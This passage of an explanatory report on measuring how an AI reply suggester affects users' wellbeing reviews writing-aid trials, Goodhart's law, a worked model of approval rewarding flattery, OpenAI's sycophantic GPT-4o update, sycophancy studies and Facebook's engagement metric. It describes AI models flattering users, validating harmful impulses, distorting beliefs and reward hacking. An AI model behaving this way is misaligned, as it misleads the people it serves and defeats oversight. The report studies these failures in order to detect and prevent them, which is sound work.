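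Within the co-writing groups, people who accepted more suggestions felt less agency. Acceptance rate had a correlation of −0.43 with the ownership slider and between −0.24 and −0.35 with the other measures of ownership, control and leadership. Some of this lower sense of agency is accurate, because a person who lets the AI write more of a letter has less claim to it. People who felt less involved from the start may also have accepted more. Higher acceptance was associated with a better experience of the tool (0.22) but had no significant relationship with any change in wellbeing. Tuning Ami for acceptance could therefore make it more popular and weaken users' sense of agency, with no sign of better wellbeing.

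In written comments, 12% of scaffolding users said that the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of co-writers. Co-writers more often said that Ami interrupted their train of thought (13% against 6%). But suggested text can also prompt thought, as questions do. One co-writer mostly ignored the suggested text and still said that "it spurred my thought process". Measured by acceptance rate, the suggestions this person ignored would count as failures.

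### Trials that included people without AI

*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison that the gratitude experiment lacks. The researchers recruited 1,187 Japanese adults with at least mild symptoms of depression. Two groups took the same six-week online course in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Each week they watched a video and wrote about a troubling situation in a seven-column form. Software responded to one group's writing with sympathy and advice, while the other group got neutral replies such as "Uh-huh". The researchers didn't tell people in either group which version they had. A third group was put on a waiting list.

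The feedback raised the odds that someone would do the writing exercise in a given week by about 23%. But average depression scores didn't differ significantly between any of the groups, either at the end or three months later. Since the course without AI wasn't significantly better than waiting, doing the exercise more often may have had little benefit.

So and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to people who had done at least half the course. Three months later, the share with scores suggesting major depression was 15 percentage points lower in the group with AI feedback than in the waiting-list group. This is weak evidence, because people who finish a course differ from people who drop out, the result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the comparison was with waiting rather than with the same course without AI. The software was also much simpler than a modern language model.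 Even so, the trial gives a clear reason not to use attendance as a measure of wellbeing.

Milham, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Journaling Enables Privacy-Preserving Behavioral Phenotyping and Real-time Risk Monitoring at Scale*, tested a journaling app on 507 young adults with mild to moderate anxiety and depression. Anxiety was 0.16 to 0.19 standard deviations lower in the app group than in the control group after eight weeks and again a month later, but these differences were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. AI analysed the entries for signs of distress and risk, so the trial is better evidence about journaling in an app than about suggestions.

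Flourish, a broader AI-powered wellbeing app, had some social benefits. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) describes a trial that gave 486 students at three American institutions either the app or a place on a waiting list for six weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term but faster among students with the app, according to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026). Students with the app also felt a little calmer, though no more energetic. Because the other students received nothing, the benefit could have come from the exercises, the AI or just the feeling of doing something about a problem.

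The result most favorable to AI comes from one of the weakest comparisons. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people talked to a chatbot about topics such as gratitude, regret or depression, while 193 others wrote about the same topics alone. People were happier straight after the chatbot on nine of the twelve topics, and the advantage was largest on the gloomiest ones. But each conversation lasted about five minutes, while the journal entries took one minute and averaged 12 words. Writing so little about depression may bring it to mind without helping people come to terms with it.

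Heffner and colleagues also found that the chatbot was more positive than the person in 90% of cases, and that people talking about negative topics gradually moved towards its tone. This shift may comfort people, or it may cut short the thinking that makes reflective writing worthwhile. We can't tell which from their experiment because they measured happiness only in the moment. *Single online self-compassion writing intervention reduces anxiety* has a better comparison but only 98 participants. People who wrote kindly about themselves became more self-compassionate with or without ChatGPT's feedback, and those who got the feedback also became less anxious. However, a significant fall in anxiety in one small group doesn't show that the feedback caused it.

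### Five days of personalised advice

A wellbeing tool could remember what users have told it, which might make its questions more relevant and users more attached to it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. Their 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking to a language model about their relationships, for example about setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that remembered earlier conversations, one with a summary of their answers to a long survey, or one with no prior information about them.

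Most of the changes came from repeated use, regardless of what information the model had. People in all three groups felt closer to the AI with each session, by about 0.19 standard deviations a day, and found it more competent and useful. By the end they were also more accepting of people seeking care and friendship from chatbots. Personalisation had no detectable effect on closeness, regret about sharing information or the number of impossible suggestions people accepted from the AI in a final task.

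The model's memory of past conversations did seem to affect what people shared. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster when the model had this memory, but people in that group didn't report opening up more than the others did. If people don't notice that they are sharing more, a consent screen on the first day won't protect them very well.

People also became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, except in the group whose model had the survey answers. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that draws on a questionnaire feels more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend. This is plausible, but after statistical correction the difference from the unpersonalised group was significant only for asking experts. The study also had no group without AI, so five days of dwelling on difficult relationships could have caused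 the declines. Akbulut and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it doesn't improve their wellbeing.

These results suggest that switching off the messaging app's memory would do little to prevent attachment. Limiting how often the app intervenes might do more, but the experiment didn't test this because all participants had the same number of sessions.

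### When to offer words, ask, stay silent or suggest a person

Suppose someone using a messaging app wants to thank a friend for helping them through a hard month. They type "Thanks for last month" and stop. The app could finish the sentence, ask a question, do nothing, or encourage them to talk to someone.

Suggested wording is most useful when writers know what they want to say but struggle to phrase it, for example because they are writing in a second language. It can also help someone start writing. The app should probably wait for the user to ask, because a suggestion such as "you were such a great help" is good enough to send and could stop them from thinking of something better.

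A question suits someone who is stuck on what to say. "What did they do that helped most?" might remind the user of the friend's phone calls every Tuesday, a detail the friend will recognise and a model could not have supplied. Questions can also save effort. In *Actor's Note* (2026), actors kept journals as their characters, with and without AI-generated questions. With the questions, they still had to find the answers themselves, but they started writing sooner, found it less of a burden and used more emotional words, especially negative ones.

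A tool can also ask what the writer is trying to achieve. In *From Intention to Text*, Fan, Davis and Viberg (2026) tested a voice assistant for academic writing that turned people's spoken plans into goals and checked drafts against them. One of the 12 users said of talking to it, "I become clearer and clearer in the process". A person operated the prototype behind the scenes, so an automated product might be clumsier.

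An app should stay silent by default while someone is writing about feelings. One second is a reasonable wait for software that finishes routine sentences, but people often need longer to remember something. Even 20 seconds was too short for one of Bui and colleagues' participants, because stopping to read each question triggered another, until "it would snowball". The app could wait longer after each question the user ignores, and let people hide the help until they want it. Some scaffolding users said they hadn't needed Ami, which is a good result for a writing exercise.

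*AI‐Enhanced Versus Clinician‐Guided Expressive Writing* (2026) reports a trical in which 120 people who had had cancer received four weeks of writing with AI support, four weeks of writing with a clinician, or their usual care. Both writing programmes reduced depression and anxiety by similar amounts, but the clinician-guided one did more to reduce fear that the cancer would get worse. This suggests that some fears need somebody who understands the illness and can respond to the person who has it. The trial had no group that wrote unaided, so its results don't show how much of the AI programme's benefit came from the AI and how much from the writing itself.

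If a user writes about wanting to die or to hurt someone, the app should stop suggesting text and show how to reach a person straight away. Less obvious cases are harder to judge. In Milham and colleagues' trial, high-risk entries tended to follow sustained low mood and low energy, while mood swings didn't predict them. Several bleak weeks are therefore a better warning sign than one rough day. The risk was highest late at night, when friends are asleep, so the app should offer a helpline that is open then. The app would have to analyse private messages to spot a pattern over weeks, and it should do so only if users have agreed first.

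In everyday cases, the person to turn to may be the friend in the chat. A user writing a long private note about feeling lonely might do better to send a friend the message "Are you free to talk tonight?" The app could offer to open the conversation, since advice alone may not be enough. *Not All Nudges Land* (2026), an early study of AI prompts in journals, found that the prompts worked better for some behaviours than others and that people don't always follow through on the intentions they write down.

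### A tool that people should come to need less

If the hints work as teaching, users should start to think of the Tuesday phone calls by themselves. Success would then include a fall in use, but so would failure, because people also stop using tools that annoy them. Suppose two users each go from 20 hints a month to 4:

| User | Long messages to friends, first month | Sent after a hint | Long messages to friends, sixth month | Sent after a hint |
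|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 20 (67%) | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| Second | 30 | 20 (67%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |

A count of hints doesn't distinguish the first user, who seems to need the app less, from the second, who has almost stopped writing to friends and depends on the app for the few messages that remain. The second user may be phoning friends instead.

The team could therefore count the tool as a success if it meets four conditions after several months. First, people use fewer hints per message. Second, the messages they write without help are at least as good as before, judged by whether they would send them again and by how their friends receive them. Third, they are no lonelier and no less willing to turn to friends for advice. Fourth, people who stop using the tool do about as well as those who continue. This last comparison needs care because people choose when to stop, and the two-week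 break from AI that Zhao and colleagues tested is a better model for it.

The app can also be designed to prompt users less over time. Each month, it might wait for a longer pause before asking a question, or it might drop a question once the user regularly answers it unprompted. Wan and Hwang's interviews suggest that some people would welcome this, since some participants used AI less once they felt able to manage.

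Some people, such as a person with dyslexia, may want suggested wording for life and should not have to wean themselves off it. A tool that gradually offered fewer suggestions would fail them. Designers should ask users whether they want to practise writing or just get help, and count falling use as success only for those who chose to practise.

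## How a measure can mislead

When people use fewer hints, they may have learned to write without them, or they may have stopped writing to their friends. Most measures of relationships and wellbeing are similarly ambiguous, and they are more likely to mislead once a company tunes a system to raise them. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits that version to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

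People use the law to describe several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

**A noisy proxy** contains random error. If half of the variation in users' ratings is noise, a reply that scores two points above average is only about one point better than average, because many of the highest scores are partly luck. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest probably isn't the best. Choosing by a noisy measure is usually still better than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) identifies an exception when a few errors are enormous compared with the real differences in quality. The highest scores then consist mostly of error, and among them a higher score goes with a lower true value.

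**A proxy that breaks under pressure** tracks the goal until a system optimises hard for it. When people write their own replies, the longer ones may well be more caring, because someone who cares has more to say. A system that learned to add words would increase length without adding care. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make a similar point about AI answers, where length may go with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they also found that optimising for an imperfect learned score can eventually lower quality, as measured by a more reliable score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains the delay. At first, the system produces the kinds of output that the score was built to judge. Strong optimisation then leads it to unfamiliar kinds, where superficial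 signs of quality dominate the score.

**A wrong goal can be measured well**, so better measurement won't fix it. An app can count messages perfectly, but the count won't show whether two friends are getting on. Strictly speaking, this isn't Goodhart's law, since the measure was never a good one, but in both cases the number can rise without anyone being better off.

**Gaming** means doing what raises a score instead of improving what the score is meant to measure. The messaging team could game its own next-day question, "Would you send this again?", by having the app ask it only after cheerful chats. The answers would improve, and someone with a quarterly target to meet could probably find a plausible justification for the change.

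### Approval, help and flattery

A measure can pass an honest test and then fail badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the messaging app adds an assistant that answers users' questions about their drafts, and users rate each answer. Let H be how much an answer really helps and F how much it flatters the writer. Users like both, but they like flattery twice as much. Flattery also does harm, because it persuades people to send messages they should have changed. Approval (P) and benefit (W) are then:

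P = H + 2F

W = H − F

Assume that H and F are independent, follow normal distributions (bell curves) and average zero. Help pushes approval and benefit in the same direction, and flattery pushes them in opposite directions, so the correlation depends on which of the two varies more:

correlation = (Var H − 2 Var F) / √[(Var H + 4 Var F) × (Var H + Var F)]

At first, the assistant flatters everyone to about the same degree. Help has a variance of 1 and flattery only 0.1, so the correlation is 0.8/√(1.4 × 1.1), or about 0.64. That is high for a measure involving people. The team would reasonably conclude that approval is a valid measure and start training the assistant to earn it.

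The assistant then learns many new ways to flatter during training, and the variance of flattery rises to 1. The correlation becomes −1/√(5 × 2), or about −0.32. The table gives the results when the assistant writes 100 answers and the app shows the one with the highest expected approval.

| | Flattery varies little | Flattery varies as much as help |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of flattery | 0.1 | 1 |
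| Correlation of approval with benefit | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| Help in the chosen answer, compared with average | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| Flattery in the chosen answer, compared with average | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| Benefit of the chosen answer, compared with average | +1.7 | −1.1 |

The last figure comes from this calculation. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Approval now has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, so the winning answer has an approval score of about 5.6. Each extra point of approval goes with 0.2 points less benefit, so the winning answer's benefit is about 5.6 × −0.2, or −1.1, compared with an average of 0 for an answer picked at random.

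Users' tastes haven't changed in this example. They liked flattery just as much when the measure passed its test, but flattery varied too little then for that to matter. The correlation reaches zero when the variance of flattery is 0.5, and the approval ratings don't reveal that point. The chosen answers are also more helpful than average in both columns, so a reviewer who checked only for helpfulness would find nothing wrong.

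### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the terms of the example above, the primary signal had kept the variance of flattery low.

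Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' vague concerns and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

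The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it partly repeated the measure that OpenAI had just added to training. The test used thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn them in a test too.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, and to give hands-on testing more weight.

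OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. The thumbs signal may therefore be less to blame than people usually think. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to resent, but it won't help with flattery they continue to enjoy.

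### What people reward with a good rating

Approval might favour agreement in many products, or the problem with GPT-4o might have come from an unlucky combination of changes. The best experimental evidence is about advice on personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked to a model about a real conflict from their past, and the model either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

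On seven-point scales, people who got endorsement rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In their letters to the other person, half of the people who got endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who met with disapproval.

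Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people contrite. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and an apology isn't always the right outcome. But in the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in situations where online readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong, and the effects on both judgements were larger. Fortune (2026) reports that participants also rated the endorsing and disapproving answers as about equally objective, which suggests that users may not notice flattery and so won't rate an answer lower for it.

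In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) looked at more ordinary tasks. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two sycophantic versions were told to do the reverse to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions. In the first study, 200 people discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline.

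In the second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft alone, asked the AI for feedback at least twice and then revised the email themselves. A separate language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which version of the AI had given the feedback.

| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after a user pushes back | Gain in email quality | Words added to the email |
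|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 | 8.8 |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so comparisons are mainly useful within each column. All four versions had similar knowledge but differed greatly in how often they kept an answer under pressure. People rated neither sycophantic version significantly differently from the baseline, even though the strongly sycophantic one changed its answer almost every time. However, they were discussing opinions and had little chance to catch the AI in an error.

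Final email quality didn't differ significantly between the versions, so the flattering feedback did no visible harm and the more critical feedback brought no visible benefit. But the emails were easy, and the margin of error is wide enough that the objective version's users could have ended up as much as 0.18 points ahead of the baseline's, more than half of the average gain. A team that chose between these versions by their ratings would still have dropped the objective one, even though its users' emails weren't significantly worse.

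Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the AI expressed it, because their instructions changed both. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately in one experiment. People rated endorsing answers as better whether the tone was warm or machine-like, so they probably like agreement itself to some degree. A team therefore can't count on a friendlier tone to make disagreement as well liked as agreement.

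Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary. The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

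The pattern reversed when people seemed to have acted on the AI's judgements or scripts. In one group of about 50 cases, especially relevant to a messaging app, people had sent partners, relatives and love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations favourably. A later rating can therefore catch a message that someone regrets, but it may never catch a mistake that they don't recognise.

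The reversal is partly true by definition, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to find these cases. People who click a rating button also aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts people's choices and supplies a reward for training. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgement. This didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. A preference model trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness therefore seems safer than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

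### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A social goal still has to be measured through a proxy. In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" to strengthen people's relationships and improve their wellbeing. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to show what followed. They also found that a decline in commenting, liking and sharing was a less public motive for the change.

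Facebook had little more than a month to turn the goal into a formula, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. In the resulting formula, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without comment 5, and a "significant" comment 30. A comment could count as significant if it contained at least five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, which was 0.3 for strangers. An insult of five different words from a stranger would therefore apparently have earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes before any multiplier.

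Survey respondents had already said they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on others sharing their posts. Facebook used the answers to adjust its weights but still gave shares five points or more.

The change worked by most of Facebook's own measures. Comments declined more slowly, and more people used Facebook each day. People found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. That November, a researcher at the company found that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

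Comments are a decent sign of closeness when friends comment because they are close. Facebook raised the number of comments partly by showing people things to argue about, so comments stopped being a reliable sign of closeness. Publishers and politicians then began to game the measure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of Facebook's change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works".

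Parties and publishers had reasons to blame an algorithm for their own choices, and none of this evidence is a controlled comparison. Facebook replied in a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that research on wellbeing had driven the change, that political division in the United States began growing long before social media, and that divisive material also spreads on messaging apps that don't rank posts. These are fair points about whether Facebook divided society, but they don't answer the narrower complaint that its score rewarded arguments as if they were friendly exchanges.

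Facebook used the faulty measure, a score called MSI, to judge proposals for fixing it. Its staff found that removing one part of the formula, a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of shares, reduced false content about health and civic matters. Facebook made that change for those topics in 2020. When the staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but a memo about the meeting records that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Integrity staff had also raised concerns about amplifying anger, as Nieman Lab (2021) reports, but Facebook didn't cut the "angry" reaction to zero points until late 2020.

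### A mood score and the conversations people avoid

A team might hope to avoid Facebook's mistake by measuring feelings instead of clicks. For example, the messaging app could ask both friends each evening to rate how they feel from 0 to 10, and reward the suggestions that came before high ratings.

Suppose one friend has cancelled dinner three times and the other is hurt. If the hurt friend says so, the conversation lowers their mood by 2 points for three days. It also eases the tension between them, and from the fourth day on their mood is half a point higher than if they had said nothing. The table adds up the daily differences.

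| Days since the conversation | Total effect on mood |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 |
| 7 | −4 |
| 14 | −0.5 |
| 15 | 0 |
| 30 | +7.5 |

Even if every survey answer were honest and accurate, a team that measured mood for a day, a week or even a fortnight would conclude that the conversation had been a mistake, and the app would learn to suggest "No worries!" to people with a real complaint. The gratitude exercise in Bui and colleagues' experiment also increased negative feelings, though few people would call thanking a parent a mistake.

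Measuring mood for a month would fix this example, but exams, holidays and illness also affect people's moods in that time, so the effect of one message is much harder to detect. Some necessary conversations never improve anyone's mood, so mood is the wrong goal for them, however long the team measures it. Telling a friend that the friendship is over, for example, may make both people miserable for a long time and still be right.

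The team's own next-day question could also mislead, because a system tuned to raise the share of messages that people would send again could drift towards bland ones. People rarely regret "No problem!", which commits them to nothing, whereas an honest message about feeling hurt can go wrong. The team could also ask, "Was there something you wish you had said?" But the team shouldn't reward difficult conversations, since the app would then provoke quarrels about nothing. The earlier rule that suggestions must preserve a user's complaints is safer because it sets a limit and gives the system nothing to maximise.

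### Warning signs

The team can look for several signs of trouble before it has any data on long-term outcomes:

- The target rises while measures that should rise with it stay flat. If the next-day share goes from 80% to 90% and friends' ratings of the same chats don't move, the system may have found a shortcut.
- A simple feature of the suggestions changes sharply, such as their length or the number of compliments, questions or exclamation marks. In the flattery example, the team could have seen the spread of flattery growing before it knew anything about benefit.
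- The target's correlation with a better measure weakens among suggestions from the new system. The highest-scoring suggestions deserve a separate check, because that is where a proxy tends to fail first.
- People who read the top-scoring suggestions dislike them. Reading 50 of them takes less than an afternoon.
- Someone wants to change the definition of the measure just after a bad result, or rejects a repair because it would lower the score.

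None of these is proof. Suggestions might get longer because the old ones were too short, and friends' ratings might stay flat because they were already high.

### Defences and their limits

**Several measures** together are less likely to mislead than one. In the flattery example, suppose the team adds a flattery detector whose random error varies as much as flattery does. If the app picks the best of 100 answers by approval minus twice the detector's score, the average loss of 1.1 becomes a gain of 1.1. Even a poor second measure can help a lot if it covers what the first one misses. But if the detector registers only half of the flattery, the gain falls to zero, and training on the combined score will tend to favour whatever kinds of flattery the detector misses. The measures must also fail in different ways. OpenAI's A/B test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage,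 and all three can favour an agreeable model.

**Guardrail metrics** stop a launch if something important gets worse. For the reply suggester, these might include friends' ratings and the share of messages that people delete or apologise for. Guardrails catch large losses better than small ones. If ten launches each lower friends' ratings by half a percent, and each test is too small to detect the drop, the total loss is about 5%. The team should therefore occasionally compare the current app with a much older version. It should also choose guardrails carefully, because a bad one can block improvements, as Facebook's score did.

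**Held-out outcomes** are measures that the team never uses for training or routine decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking a finished system against human judgements that played no part in its training. The messaging team could interview a few dozen pairs of friends every quarter and keep the results from the people who tune the model. This protection weakens each time the team uses the held-out measure to choose a version, and after enough such choices the measure becomes another target. If the team compares 20 equally good versions on it and launches the winner, random error alone will make that version look, on average, about 1.9 standard errors better than it is.

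**Limits on optimisation** keep the system within the range where the proxy still works. Developers often set such a limit by penalising a model during training for drifting too far from an earlier version. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that optimising even a crude proxy can bring an improvement if the system's capabilities are limited enough. But a team can't tell from this result where to set the limit.

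The team's choice of what to limit also matters. In the flattery example, picking the best of 10 answers instead of 100 reduces the loss only from 1.1 to 0.7, because the measure already points in the wrong direction. Keeping the variance of flattery below 0.5 would prevent the loss. So the penalty for drifting, which holds back new kinds of flattery, probably helps more here than choosing from fewer answers. When the proxy is sound, though, either limit reduces the gain. With little flattery, picking from 10 answers instead of 100 would cut it from 1.7 to 1.0.

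**A score is harder to game when the people it rewards don't control it.** The team can fix the definition of each measure before a test starts and have someone outside the team calculate the results. Keeping part of the formula secret would also help, but users deserve an explanation of what the suggestions are for. A reasonable compromise is to publish the goal and the kinds of evidence behind it, and to keep the exact weights private. Outsiders can still work out a good deal about the formula by trial and error, as the political parties seem to have done with Facebook.

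**An expert veto** lets people who have used the system stop a launch even when the metrics look good. It might have stopped the GPT-4o update. But experts have their own tastes, and a team that acted on every feeling of unease would reject good changes too. The OpenAI testers who noticed something hadn't identified what it was. For the messaging app, a veto could therefore start as a two-week delay in which the objector says what they expect to go wrong and the team tests for it. If nobody can turn the objection into a test, the person with authority to stop the launch has to decide without one and should record the reason. After a year, the team can compare the objections with what happened to see whose were justified.

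## Testing the effects on people

The messaging team now has a new version of its reply suggester, which offers warmer replies and shows a hint after bad news. To learn how it affects people, the team has to give it to some users and compare them with users who don't have it.

### The order of tests and when to stop

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because they can rule out a bad version before many people have used it.

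| Test | Who takes part | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline checks | No users, only invented chats | Suggestions that break the team's rules | How anyone reacts |
| Small laboratory study | A few dozen pairs of friends | Confusing features, strong reactions and the reasons for them | Small or slow effects |
| Randomised release | Thousands of volunteers | Average effects over several weeks | Rare harms, and effects that take months |
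| Long follow-up | The same volunteers for a year | Whether effects last and whether friends grow suspicious | What happened to people who left |

In an offline check, the team might run the new version on a few thousand invented chats and count how often it suggests fully written condolences. A good result is weak evidence that the new version helps people. Suh and colleagues' assistant improved greatly with simulated users, but real people preferred it to the untrained one only half the time.

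A laboratory study is good at finding common problems. If something upsets 5% of users, a study of 60 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a comparison with 40 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so finding "no significant effect" is almost no evidence against a small effect.

The team should decide what will end each test before it starts. If it looks at the results ten times and stops at the first one that is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rules that Spotify uses for such decisions. In their simulations, they check for harm ten times during a test, with stricter thresholds to allow for the repetition, but test for benefit only once,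 at the end. This suits the messaging app, because stopping early for harm protects people, while an early benefit may just be novelty. The team's stopping rule could be:

- Pause the test at once if the app offers a breezy reply to a friend who is in danger. One case is enough.
- Check for harm every two weeks, and stop if friends' ratings are clearly worse.
- Otherwise continue to the planned date, however good the early results look.

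### From access to use

People who tap many suggestions differ from people who tap few. They may be busier, or less close to the friend they are answering, so comparing the two groups directly would mix up the effect of the suggestions with the effects of these differences. The team can instead randomise access to suggestions, as Hohenstein and colleagues did, and use that to estimate the effect of using them.

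Suppose friends rate the writer's affiliation, or warmth, on a seven-point scale. The average is 5.06 for writers with access to suggestions and 5.00 for writers without. Suggestions make up 0.15 of the messages that the first group sends and none of the second group's. Then:

implied effect of full use = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4 points

The division corrects for dilution, since only 15% of messages came from suggestions. This is an instrumental variable estimate, with randomly assigned access as the instrument.

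The 0.06 matters more than the 0.4 for the decision to launch, because it is the effect of offering people the feature and letting them use it as much as they like. The 0.4 helps explain that result. A small effect of access could mean that the suggestions do little, or that they work well but hardly anyone uses them, and the team would fix those two problems differently.

The 0.4 is also much less certain than it looks. If the 95% interval for the effect of access runs from 0.02 to 0.10, the interval for full use runs from about 0.13 to 0.67. The estimate for full use is an extrapolation, since few people send only suggestions. Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* explains that an estimate of this kind applies only to people whose use changes when they get access, so it doesn't cover users who would never tap a suggestion.

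*Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) lists four conditions that the calculation needs:

1. Access raises use.
2. Access is random.
3. Access affects the outcome only through use.
4. Access doesn't make some people use suggestions less while making others use them more.

The team can check the first condition and arrange the second. The fourth holds here because people without access can't use any suggestions. It could fail if everyone had the feature and the team randomised only a banner promoting it, since some people react against being told to use AI.

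The third condition is the most likely to fail. Someone who sees "No problem!" may think it sounds cold and type three kind sentences instead. The suggestion has changed their message even though they didn't use it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote both with and without seeing an AI suggestion. When they saw one, their texts had more words and sentiments in common with the AI's, though the increase in similarity of overall meaning wasn't statistically significant. *Reactive Writers* found that people were more likely to write about a topic if the AI had suggested it, even after allowing for the text they accepted. One participant typed fast to stop suggestions from appearing, which would count as not using them.

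Spotify recommends checking how much the answer changes if this condition is slightly wrong. For the messaging app, the results would be:

| Effect on affiliation of merely seeing suggestions | Implied effect of full use |
|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.4 |
| +0.03 | 0.2 |
| +0.06 | 0 |

Even a tiny direct effect of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale changes the estimate by half, so the team should report the 0.06 first and present the 0.4 alongside this table.

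### How many people the test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

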